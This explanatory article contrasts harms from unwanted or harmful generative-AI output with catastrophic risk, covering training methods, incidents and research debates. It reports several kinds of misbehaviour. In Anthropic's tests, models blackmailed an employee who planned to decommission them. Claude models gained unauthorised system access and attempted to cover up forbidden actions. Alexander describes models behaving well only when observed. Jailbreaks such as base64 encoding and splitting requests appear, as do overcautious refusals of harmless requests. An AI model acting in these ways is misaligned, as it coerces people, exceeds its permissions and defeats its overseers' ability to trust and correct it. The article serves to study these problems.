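# Disinformation and unwanted AI output: how these harms are distinguished from catastrophic risk

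## Generative models, their harms and the terms used

A generative model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The most familiar are large language models, which write prose and computer code. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic, run on them. People use these systems for drafting, translation, programming and other everyday work. They can also write propaganda, abuse and instructions for doing harm, and the possible harms differ enormously in scale.

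Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a test in October 2019 in which a freely available language model wrote fake comments on a proposed change in Idaho to Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A program submitted 1,001 of them to the government's consultation website over four days, and they made up 55.3% of all the comments there. Weiss then withdrew them. In a survey, 108 people tried to tell which comments the machine had written, and they classified the machine's comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Fake comments are older than generative models. In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator collected about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, and by Weiss's account search-and-replace programs had produced 96% of them. Analysts could identify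 those afterwards because the sentences followed templates, which the 2019 comments did not.

A model that helps someone start an epidemic is at the other end of the range. No known epidemic has begun this way, so the evidence consists of suspicious requests and experiments. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cites five cases from a report by Anthropic in which users wanted Claude's help in making pathogens or toxins more dangerous and concealed their locations. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, adds that the users were scientists and that Anthropic blocked the chats although no law required it to. The users' research could have supported a biological weapon, but this does not show that anyone meant to build one.

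It is also unclear how much a model's advice helps at the laboratory bench. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled building a virus from scratch. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the formal account of the trial, 5.2% of the group with models finished the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the group without. That is roughly four people compared with five, too few to reveal a modest effect in either direction. Active Site also reported that the group with models had more success on 16 of 17 measures. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than the ones in the trial.

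These cases share a mechanism but differ in nearly everything else, so it is fair to ask whether they are one problem or two. In both, a person types a request, and the company behind the model uses much the same training to influence whether the model answers or declines. But Weiss could undo the damage by withdrawing the comments, which is impossible with a virus that is already spreading. Some researchers doubt that the distinction is so clear, arguing that enough small harms could weaken a society until it suffers a catastrophe. The answer affects how developers divide their effort and whether success in suppressing offensive text is a reason to worry less about the larger danger.

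### How training shapes what a model writes

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers gather a very large body of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. To write, it picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 learned in this way from 8 million web pages.

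Nothing in this procedure rewards truth or decency. Web pages contain lies and insults, and a good predictor of web pages can reproduce both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, treated this as a mismatch of goals, since a good guess about the next word on a page is not the same thing as a useful and safe answer. Working at OpenAI, they added a second phase of training to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2:

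1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several machine-written answers to the same request from best to worst. A separate "reward model" learned to predict their preferences and express them as a score.
3. GPT-3 wrote fresh answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more probable.

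This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became the dominant way of steering language models. It needs a brake, because a model that chases the score alone can drift into degenerate text that happens to please the reward model. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, give the usual adjustment to the reward:

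r′ = r − (1/β) × D(p, p₀)

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the model in training, p₀ is the same model before this phase began, and D measures how much the probabilities from p and p₀ differ. A small β makes the penalty heavy. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) compares the penalty to an elastic band, because it lets the model move towards what people prefer but not far from where it started.

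Ouyang and colleagues found that the resulting models, which they named InstructGPT, improved on GPT-3. Contractors preferred the largest model's answers to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. These preferences are the judgments of a small group, whose members agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and in tasks such as summarising it invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the models generally followed instructions, even harmful ones. When asked to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Its developers had not yet trained it to refuse such requests, as developers now commonly do.

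Training of this sort can make an unwanted answer extremely rare but not impossible, because it only changes probabilities. The function that produces these probabilities gives every token a value above zero, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the values for its tokens. Software can discard the least likely tokens at each step, but this offers limited protection when a harmful answer consists of ordinary words.

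Bad answers also become harder to reduce as they become rarer. Zhao and colleagues explain that standard algorithms learn from the answers a model gives during training, so they directly reduce the chance of a bad answer only when it appears, which happens less often as the model improves. The researchers isolated this problem in a toy experiment in which a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, few enough to calculate the exact chance of a bad word, usually a swear word. Standard training reduced that chance quickly at first and then barely at all. Their own method, which uses a second model to search for bad answers and then makes those answers less likely, reduced it much further with almost no loss in average score.

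Even rare failures happen regularly when a model has many users. A failure that occurs once in a million answers will occur about a thousand times in a billion. A thousand usable answers on making a virus more contagious could do far more damage than a thousand stray insults. Users can also deliberately make failures more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, that people can still sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

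### Terms for falsehood, cause and scale

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person who spreads it. A person who believes a chatbot's wrong election date and shares it is spreading misinformation. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, so the same wrong date becomes disinformation when a campaigner posts it to stop opponents from voting. Because the wording may be identical in both cases, a filter that examines only the text cannot tell them apart.

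An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed effort to change what a population believes or does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators, very likely in Russia, who used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a supposed institute of experts in Israel, whose "sovereignty index" flattered Russia. Most of the posts drew few views. Such an operation does not have to rely on false text. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, including some real scholarship published under the wrong author's name.

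Two further terms classify harms by their cause. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses a model to cause. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT write comments in the voices of ordinary Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills. The model refused when the same users wanted personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. Malfunction is harm caused by a model failing or behaving in a way nobody intended, such as leaving an allergy out of a summary of a patient's notes.

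Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI largely by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and the effects of widespread adoption, such as lost jobs. The cause of a harm does not show how bad it could get, so these categories do not separate harms like the fake comments from harms like the epidemic. Malicious use includes both manipulation of opinion and biological weapons, and malfunctions include both invented facts and loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction and nobody has a clear way to restore it.

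Alignment is the technical problem of building AI that tries to do what its designers want. To train InstructGPT, for example, OpenAI used contractors' rankings of answers to move GPT-3 towards the helpful, honest and harmless answers the company wanted. Successful alignment does not guarantee safety. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, warned that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse, including for convincing misinformation.

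The remaining terms concern scale. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm that is sudden or irreversible, such as an engineered epidemic that kills millions of people, though laws and company policies set different numerical thresholds. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, as would happen if AI systems took power from people for good. An epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild.

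### GPT-2 and staged release

Disinformation was an early reason for caution about releasing language models. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released a much smaller version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mainly its weights). OpenAI feared that people would use the full version for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. None of these harms involved mass death, although the company pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with a longer history of debate over what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

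In May it adopted the name "staged release" for a plan to publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. A version with 355 million parameters came out that month, and OpenAI followed it with one of 774 million in August. Outside institutions received the larger models early so that they could study them. The full model came out in November, and OpenAI published what it and its partners had learned:

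- In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version before it.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, among them white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for a detector working alone.
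- It had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating. The lack of visible misuse is hard to interpret. The staged release may have provided useful time, or the danger may have been slight to begin with, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Weiss's test used the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February, with some extra training on earlier public comments, so producing short fake comments did not require the large model that OpenAI was holding back.

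GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water. By July 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and their successors are stronger. There are also more reasons for caution. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Disinformation, an older concern, remains a problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian-linked network that used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments for accounts on X and Telegram.

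The same companies now face both concerns, which raises three questions: what harms generative models cause, whether those harms are a separate problem from mass death and loss of control over AI, and what developers, governments and the public are doing about them.

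## Unwanted output, harmful output and misalignment

When people complain about something a model has written, they may mean that its developer never wanted it to write such a thing, or that the text hurts someone. Both complaints are often true at once, but either can be true alone. Unwanted output is content that a model produces against its developer's intention, whether or not it harms anyone. Harmful output can be exactly what a developer was after. Asking about intention and harm separately gives four combinations:

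| | Harms nobody | Harms someone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer wanted it | An accurate translation of a letter | Propaganda from a model that a propagandist trained to write it |
| Developer did not want it | A refusal to answer an innocent question | A summary of a patient's notes that leaves out an allergy |

A model can produce harmful output while doing what its developer wants. Suppose a propagandist takes a freely available model, trains it further on his party's pamphlets and asks for 500 letters to newspapers in the voices of invented citizens. If the letters come out as he hoped, the model is aligned with the man who shaped it, and a technique that made models follow their developers' wishes more closely would only help him. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute tested much the same approach with GPT-2 in 2019. If the propagandist instead gets the letters from ChatGPT by hiding their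 purpose, the wording may be identical, but the letters are unwanted output because OpenAI tries to prevent this use. Better alignment with OpenAI's wishes could stop them.

Who counts as the developer also matters. One company may train a model, a second may build it into a product with its own instructions, and a customer may train it further. The simplest rule is that the developer is whoever last shaped the model's behaviour before the user made a request. Even then, the developers of a general-purpose model never consider most of its answers in advance. They have broad policies, and a model can apply a policy in ways nobody at the company foresaw.

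### Gemini and Grok

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and it appeared to refuse to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", and Google paused the image tool, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity, but a user who asks for a white veterinarian with a dog should get one. Raghavan blamed two faults. The tuning did not allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as historical scenes.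 The model also became more cautious over time than Google intended, and treated some harmless requests as sensitive.

By this account, Google wanted variety in general but not among Nazi soldiers. Google gave the account while under attack, but it fits the company's decision to stop generating any pictures of people about three weeks after launch. The critics were right that the variety was deliberate, but that does not mean Google wanted the pictures that caused the outrage. Those pictures count as unwanted output. They did fairly slight harm, mainly offence and a false impression of history, while the refusals mostly wasted users' time.

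Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, caused more serious offence in July 2025, when it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI deleted posts and apologised. It blamed a change to the software around the model, which had restored old instructions to be blunt, not to worry about offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Some of those posts were extremist. xAI had at some point wanted bluntness, much as Google had wanted variety, but disowned the result. The output was unwanted and harmful, but it followed fairly naturally from an instruction someone at the company had written.

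The developer's intention is harder to establish in the case of Grok's sexualised images. In the first days of 2026, users of X had Grok alter photographs of real women, and in some cases of minors, to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers and about a week later announced that it had blocked such edits of real people. Musk maintained that Grok should allow partial nudity only for imaginary adults, which would make these images unwanted. But xAI had chosen to offer a permissive image generator, and it left the fault in place for days after complaints began. It at least tolerated the results, which falls somewhere between wanting and not wanting them. The harm is much clearer, because the images showed identifiable people who had not consented.

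### Christiano's case for separating alignment from content rules

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in 2022 that people should not confuse alignment with how companies were using it at the time. In the technical sense he meant, existing models were already mildly misaligned, because they often did things their designers had not wanted. Christiano thought it useful to try out alignment methods on these models. He was especially interested in training models to be honest, which he expected to become harder and more important once people could no longer check a model's claims about the world themselves.

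Christiano also argued that a company that had solved alignment could decide whether its system wrote sexual content or commented on current politics. Another company could decide the opposite, customers could choose between them, and legislators could restrict both. Which content to allow is a separate decision, because a method that reliably makes a model do what its designer wants can produce either a restrictive chatbot or a permissive one. Christiano had private views on that decision but did not consider it an alignment researcher's business to push either way. He did want to push for one decision, that nobody should deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

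Christiano also worried that companies would use alignment methods to make extremely cautious chatbots, and that people would see these as the field's main achievement. Users irritated by the chatbots might then conclude that alignment means making AI inoffensive, and oppose all alignment work, including the research that could prevent human extinction. He put the risk that AI causes an irreversible catastrophe, such as extinction, at around 10–20%.

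Alignment leaves the choice of content open almost by definition. In the Gemini affair, for example, Google had a policy on how to depict people but could not get its model to apply it sensibly. Better alignment would have helped Google carry out that policy or any other.

The backlash, by contrast, is a prediction, and the evidence Christiano's readers offered for it was anecdotal. One recalled that Stability AI had delayed its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 to retrain it on pictures without sexual content. The new version seemed worse at drawing people, and at least one annoyed user bought a machine with four powerful AI chips to train a model independently. Another commenter thought alignment had already turned into forcing AI to express the correct politics. Christiano answered that even in the work on ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness each mattered more than political correctness.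 In Morris's account of the Gemini case, critics were angry at Google, which is some evidence that people can blame a company's policy without blaming a field of research.

One commenter doubted that there would be much backlash in a competitive market, because unhappy users could switch to another product. A backlash would be likely only if economies of scale left a few large companies, all of them too cautious for many users. But those companies could have unprecedented power, and the commenter thought that people might then reasonably fear alignment itself, since it makes AI serve whoever designed it. The commenter added that some people think such a concentration of power could be worse than extinction.

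Christiano disagreed on several points. He wrote that people get angry about products they never use, just as someone who finds most houses ugly still has to spend time in other people's houses. He did expect a small number of very expensive training runs, but he thought developers would compete on price and earn reasonable profit margins, because cartels are illegal and high prices attract new competitors. The commenter replied that companies could collude without raising prices, for instance by giving all their models the same ideology, and so gain enormous cultural power. Christiano thought this would probably be illegal too if it served the companies' preferences instead of their customers', and that it would make the companies an obvious political target. He thought such collusion was most plausible as a move by whichever side was winning a wider cultural conflict.

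He advised people who stood to lose from such a conflict to oppose AI development itself rather than hope that nobody would be able to control AI. He also doubted that anyone could build a technique that served humanity's overall values but could not serve those of a smaller group. The commenter was less sure, because a small group's values might not be well defined if moral progress depends on a large and varied population.

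These answers support the distinction, but they do less to remove the fear. If alignment leaves the choice of content to developers, that includes powerful and badly behaved developers. Any claim that competition would restrain them is an economic forecast.

### Alexander's inference from chatbots to control

In December 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander drew a more alarming lesson from the same chatbots. His blog, Astral Codex Ten, described how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. The researchers had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate, and skilled users could still get violent scenes out of the model. OpenAI then used the same basic method for ChatGPT with far greater resources. Users soon found that ChatGPT would explain how to hot-wire a car if they made the request in base64,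 an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

Alexander argued that whether or not people cared about stolen cars or racist remarks, OpenAI did, and it had used the best methods available without getting the model it wanted. People in the field admitted to him that they had no better technique for more powerful future systems.

He suspected that each further batch of 6,000 examples might halve the failures again without ever reaching zero. If f₀ is the initial rate of failure and n the number of examples, the rate that remains is

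f = f₀ × 2^(−n/6000)

Reducing the rate of bad answers from one in a hundred to one in a million would take between 13 and 14 halvings, or about 80,000 examples. The actual number of examples would probably be higher, because rare failures are harder to train away, as Zhao and colleagues found.

Penalising one fault can make another more common. Alexander guessed that OpenAI's contractors were rewarding answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims can conflict. When ChatGPT lacked the information to answer a question, it made up a confident answer. When someone asked about the difference in height between men and women, it gave a false answer that sounded safer than the true one. Gemini's historical pictures look like another example, because tuning against one inaccuracy, showing everyone as the same ethnicity, produced a different one.

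Alexander worried most about a model intelligent enough to understand its training. Such a model could behave well while people were watching and differently later, and the training would reward the pretence. He expected OpenAI to fix the failures that were embarrassing it at the time and to reach roughly the ordinary standard of computer security, which most people rely on even though determined experts can break it. That might be adequate for several generations of products, but not once a single failure could be disastrous or an AI behaved differently when unobserved.

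Unwanted chatbot output shows a lack of control over AI only if the company could not have prevented it. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one of Alexander's readers argued that OpenAI could have removed unwanted material before training, but nobody wanted to spend the time reviewing so much text, so the company trained on everything and then tried to suppress parts of the result. On this view, control was possible but took more work than the company was willing to do. That is a fair correction, but a safeguard protects nobody if a company finds it too expensive to use. The reader proposed training a model, tracing each bad answer to the data behind it, removing that data and training again from scratch, which would have to wait until computing power was much cheaper.

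The output must also reflect something other than lack of skill. Another reader complained that ChatGPT repeatedly failed to put four digits in descending order. OpenAI surely did not want that, but it is weak evidence about what the model was trying to do, and a more capable model would get the answer right. The hot-wiring instructions are better evidence because the model could decline the request in plain English. It had some ability to do what OpenAI wanted but did not use it when the same request came in code.

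In most of Alexander's examples, someone worked hard to get the forbidden answer. The model obeyed a user against its developer's wishes. That is a failure of the developer's control, and it could be deadly if the user wanted to make a virus, but it differs from a system doing harm that nobody asked for. Answers obtained this way also reveal little about ordinary use. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) warned that brief interactions with models are often misleading. A single screenshot of an insult cannot show how often a model insults people or why.

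Evidence of unrequested harm has since appeared. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers had deliberately switched off safeguards against hacking, and in the first three incidents a faulty set-up had exposed the models to the internet, so the incidents do not show how products behave in normal use. They are still much closer to what Alexander feared than an insult that a journalist persuades a chatbot to produce.

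The opposite inference, that future AI will be safe because today's chatbots behave well, is even weaker. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes two OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that existing methods rely on people supervising AI, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Controlling today's chatbots would therefore remove only one reason for alarm, the failure to control them. A company could eliminate offensive text without testing its methods on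 a system that its staff cannot check.

### Casper on the overlap with present-day work

Christiano and Alexander disagree less than they seem to, because Christiano wrote about which content a developer should choose, and Alexander about whether a developer can enforce any choice at all. They do differ on political strategy. Christiano wanted to keep efforts to prevent extinction separate from disputes over offensive chatbots, whereas Alexander thought that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared deadly AI should work together, because both needed companies to gain control of their models.

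Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up this second theme in a direct reply to Christiano. He accepted that a backlash was possible but rejected any suggestion that existential safety was separate from problems with self-driving cars, biased algorithms or the misuse of image generators. He gave three reasons for working on such problems. First, they matter in themselves, as health and development do. Second, solving them would produce tools and institutions that could be reused when the stakes are higher. A reliable self-driving car, for instance, needs ways of detecting unfamiliar situations, and laws against the misuse of image generators would define harm and create obstacles to releasing risky systems. Third, working on them would help build alliances with critics of work on existential risk, many of whom were natural allies but felt that its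 supporters looked down on them. Casper considered this dismissiveness a much bigger cause of hostility to alignment than overcautious chatbots.

Some commenters took the opposite view. One argued that the engineers who build AI see many campaigners against bias as scolds, and that researchers on existential risk would have more influence if they kept their distance from those campaigners. Casper and this commenter both made claims about how particular groups would react, and neither offered evidence beyond personal experience.

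Christiano answered that he agreed with most of Casper's reply and thought some present-day applications of alignment might deserve to be top priorities. But he wanted to be open about the purpose of his own research, which was to detect when a model produces a familiar-looking answer by an unfamiliar internal process. He had in mind an AI that reports what a human would say instead of what is true, or one that behaves differently when it believes no one is testing it. The work would seem strangely roundabout if judged as a contribution to road safety. Christiano also expected the regulation needed for catastrophic risk to look very different from rules on discrimination or autonomous weapons.

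Casper could not think of a tool that would find dangerous hidden faults in an advanced model but be useless for finding ordinary ones. A commenter suggested a lie detector for AI. A self-driving car usually crashes because it failed to perceive or predict something, not because it concealed a safe route, so a lie detector would not help. Casper pointed out that the proposed detector used a general technique, comparing a model's internal activity on contrasting statements, that could be adapted to other purposes. The disagreement was about whether research improves the general technique, which everyone can use, or only its application to lying. This differs between projects, so the amount of overlap between the two fields also varies.

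### Whether training carries over to wider behaviour

Researchers can test part of the dispute by experimenting on language models. If training a model to write acceptable text also makes it act well in unfamiliar situations, then work on unwanted output contributes to more general safety. Otherwise, a model that is polite as a chatbot could still be dangerous when it acts as an agent.

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to misbehave broadly after further training on something narrow. For instance, a model further trained only to write insecure code may start giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why some questions draw much worse answers than others. They varied the pace of training to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better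 elsewhere, and found no convincing example. The model's internal activity while reading a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted internal activity in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated test questions. This suggests that the narrow lesson and the wider misbehaviour rely on some of the same internal mechanisms, which would make it hard to change one behaviour without affecting others.

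Good lessons appear to spread less readily. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a behaviour seen in Anthropic's tests, which placed Claude in fictional dilemmas as an agent with tools such as e-mail. In one test, the model is given information that an employee plans to decommission it and is having an affair. Some models resorted to blackmail. One model's written justification was that its assigned goal of serving American interests outweighed the objection to using someone's private life as leverage.

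Anthropic had already given these models safety training, but the great majority of it was ordinary chat without tools. That had worked well enough for models that people mainly used for chat, but it had not reliably taught models how to behave as agents with access to tools such as e-mail. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that, in this unfamiliar role, the models fell back on patterns from the text they had originally learned to predict, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In a related test, misbehaviour was considerably more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

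The researchers then compared ways of repairing the fault by further training Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured how often it took a harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Approximate size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
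| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasons explained | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons explained | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example in that set showed an AI behaving correctly in a situation very like the test, yet the examples taught the model little. Adding the reasons for the behaviour made a large difference. The last row is more important for the question of overlap. In those examples, a person asked for advice, perhaps on whether to break a rule for a good purpose, and Claude replied thoughtfully but took no action itself. Yet this training improved the model's conduct as an agent as much as 28 times more material resembling the test did. The quality of the advice mattered, because the rate of harmful actions went back up to 19% when the researchers left out a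 step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

Training a model on examples that closely resemble a test can make a developer who sees only the test score think the problem is solved. Such training lowered the measured misbehaviour without much improvement in broader automated audits, while the model trained on advice did better in the audits as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on examples resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in them, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

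In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably, few of which resembled the tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in separate runs the gains from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. A further experiment used training exercises in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. The researchers added descriptions of tools that the model did not need, without changing the request, and saw a small but significant increase in how fast performance improved in the agent tests. Training a model to decline harmful requests in chat can therefore improve its conduct as an agent, if the exercises are varied enough.

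These results come from one company's tests of its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, in a limited set of artificial dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why the methods work, and they do not expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also consider aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, another study from Anthropic's research programmes, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about a set of principles before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which principles they had read about. A developer therefore evidently cannot tell what a model has learned just by looking at the examples of good conduct used to train it.

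Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for fixes to ten known faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with requests designed to get round safeguards. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This is encouraging for faults that developers can already measure. But each agent worked on one fault at a time, so the results mainly show that a fix for one fault, such as deception, can still work on a different test, and are not evidence that it would prevent sabotage.

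At the end of the year, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found in their experiments that the obvious kind of training carried over badly, and they had to search for kinds that did better. The evidence gives Casper's view qualified support. Training on what a model writes can improve what it does elsewhere, but developers cannot assume that it has.

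The team's own plans also fit his view. It used to concentrate on a long-term project to understand neural networks completely. It now gives priority to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because of real cases of unwanted behaviour, such as attacks on actual computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also expects a model's written output to become a poorer guide to its alignment, because more of its reasoning may happen internally without appearing in words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

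## The kinds of societal harm and how often they are reported

Societal harm is damage to people, groups or institutions from generated content, usually spread over many separate events. Some of it comes from unwanted output, such as a chatbot abusing its own user, but much of it comes from models doing what someone asked. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 publicly reported incidents, which include examples of most of the main kinds:

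- False information: in 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a dip in the US stock market.
- Hateful or demeaning content: high-school students made a racist deepfake (a realistic imitation of a real person) in which their principal threatened Black students.
- Privacy violations: Google faced a class-action lawsuit in 2023 over collecting data from the internet to train AI.
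- Impersonation and fraud: in a case from 2019, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and defraud a company.
- Sexual abuse imagery: a college student discovered deepfake pornography of herself online.
- Psychological harm to users: Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, an incident that Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, use as an example.
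- Damage to public trust: Russian radio stations broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin in 2023, which the Kremlin blamed on hackers. Listeners who learned of the trick had some reason to doubt genuine broadcasts too.

These kinds of harm overlap, so the number of incidents of each kind depends on how a researcher sorts them. The deepfake of the principal, for example, was both racist content and an impersonation.

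### One scam sorted three ways

Sorting harms by content groups the cloned-voice fraud with other synthetic audio. It draws attention to the recording and to software that might detect a cloned voice or mark it as artificial. But as with disinformation, the content alone does not show the intent, since a film studio might clone an actor's voice with the actor's permission.

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts harms by cause, which makes the scam a case of misuse. The voice software worked well, and a more accurate version would only have helped the criminals. If the company's own chatbot had sent money to the wrong account, the loss might have been the same, but the cause would have been a malfunction and the remedy would have been greater accuracy. If such scams become common, businesses may also stop trusting telephone calls, a systemic effect that no single call would have caused.

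Some incidents have two causes. Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, admitted that he had accidentally put fake cases from Google's chatbot Bard into a legal filing. In court cases like this, Li and colleagues counted both the model's false output and the user's failure to check it as causes, because the harm required both.

Classifying harms by who is hurt identifies at least two victims of the scam: the company that lost money and the executive whose voice the criminals copied. Neither had used the voice software, so a warning on the product's website would have reached the fraudsters but not the victims. This approach helps decide who needs protection or compensation but offers little guidance on preventing the next scam.

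Real classification schemes mix these approaches. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes schemes that record why an incident occurred from schemes that record what harm it caused, and places MIT researchers' seven "domains" in the second group. Yet the domain with the most incidents is "malicious actors", which is a cause. A deliberate falsehood can be filed there, while an accidental one is filed under "misinformation". This split makes trends easy to misread. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, but that incidents involving malicious actors, particularly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022.

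### The study of 499 incidents

Li and colleagues took their cases from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, whose staff review entries by hand. They kept only incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out a third, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, because it is compiled by software and uses a broader definition of an incident. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the cases, then coded the rest independently and met periodically to settle disagreements.

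For each incident, the researchers recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of victims and every failure that contributed. When a report did not show whether anyone was hurt, they assumed someone was. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake. The totals therefore include some harm that may never have happened.

| Category | Times recorded | Most common harm in the category |
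|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Swamping places meant for human work, such as magazine submissions (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
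| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
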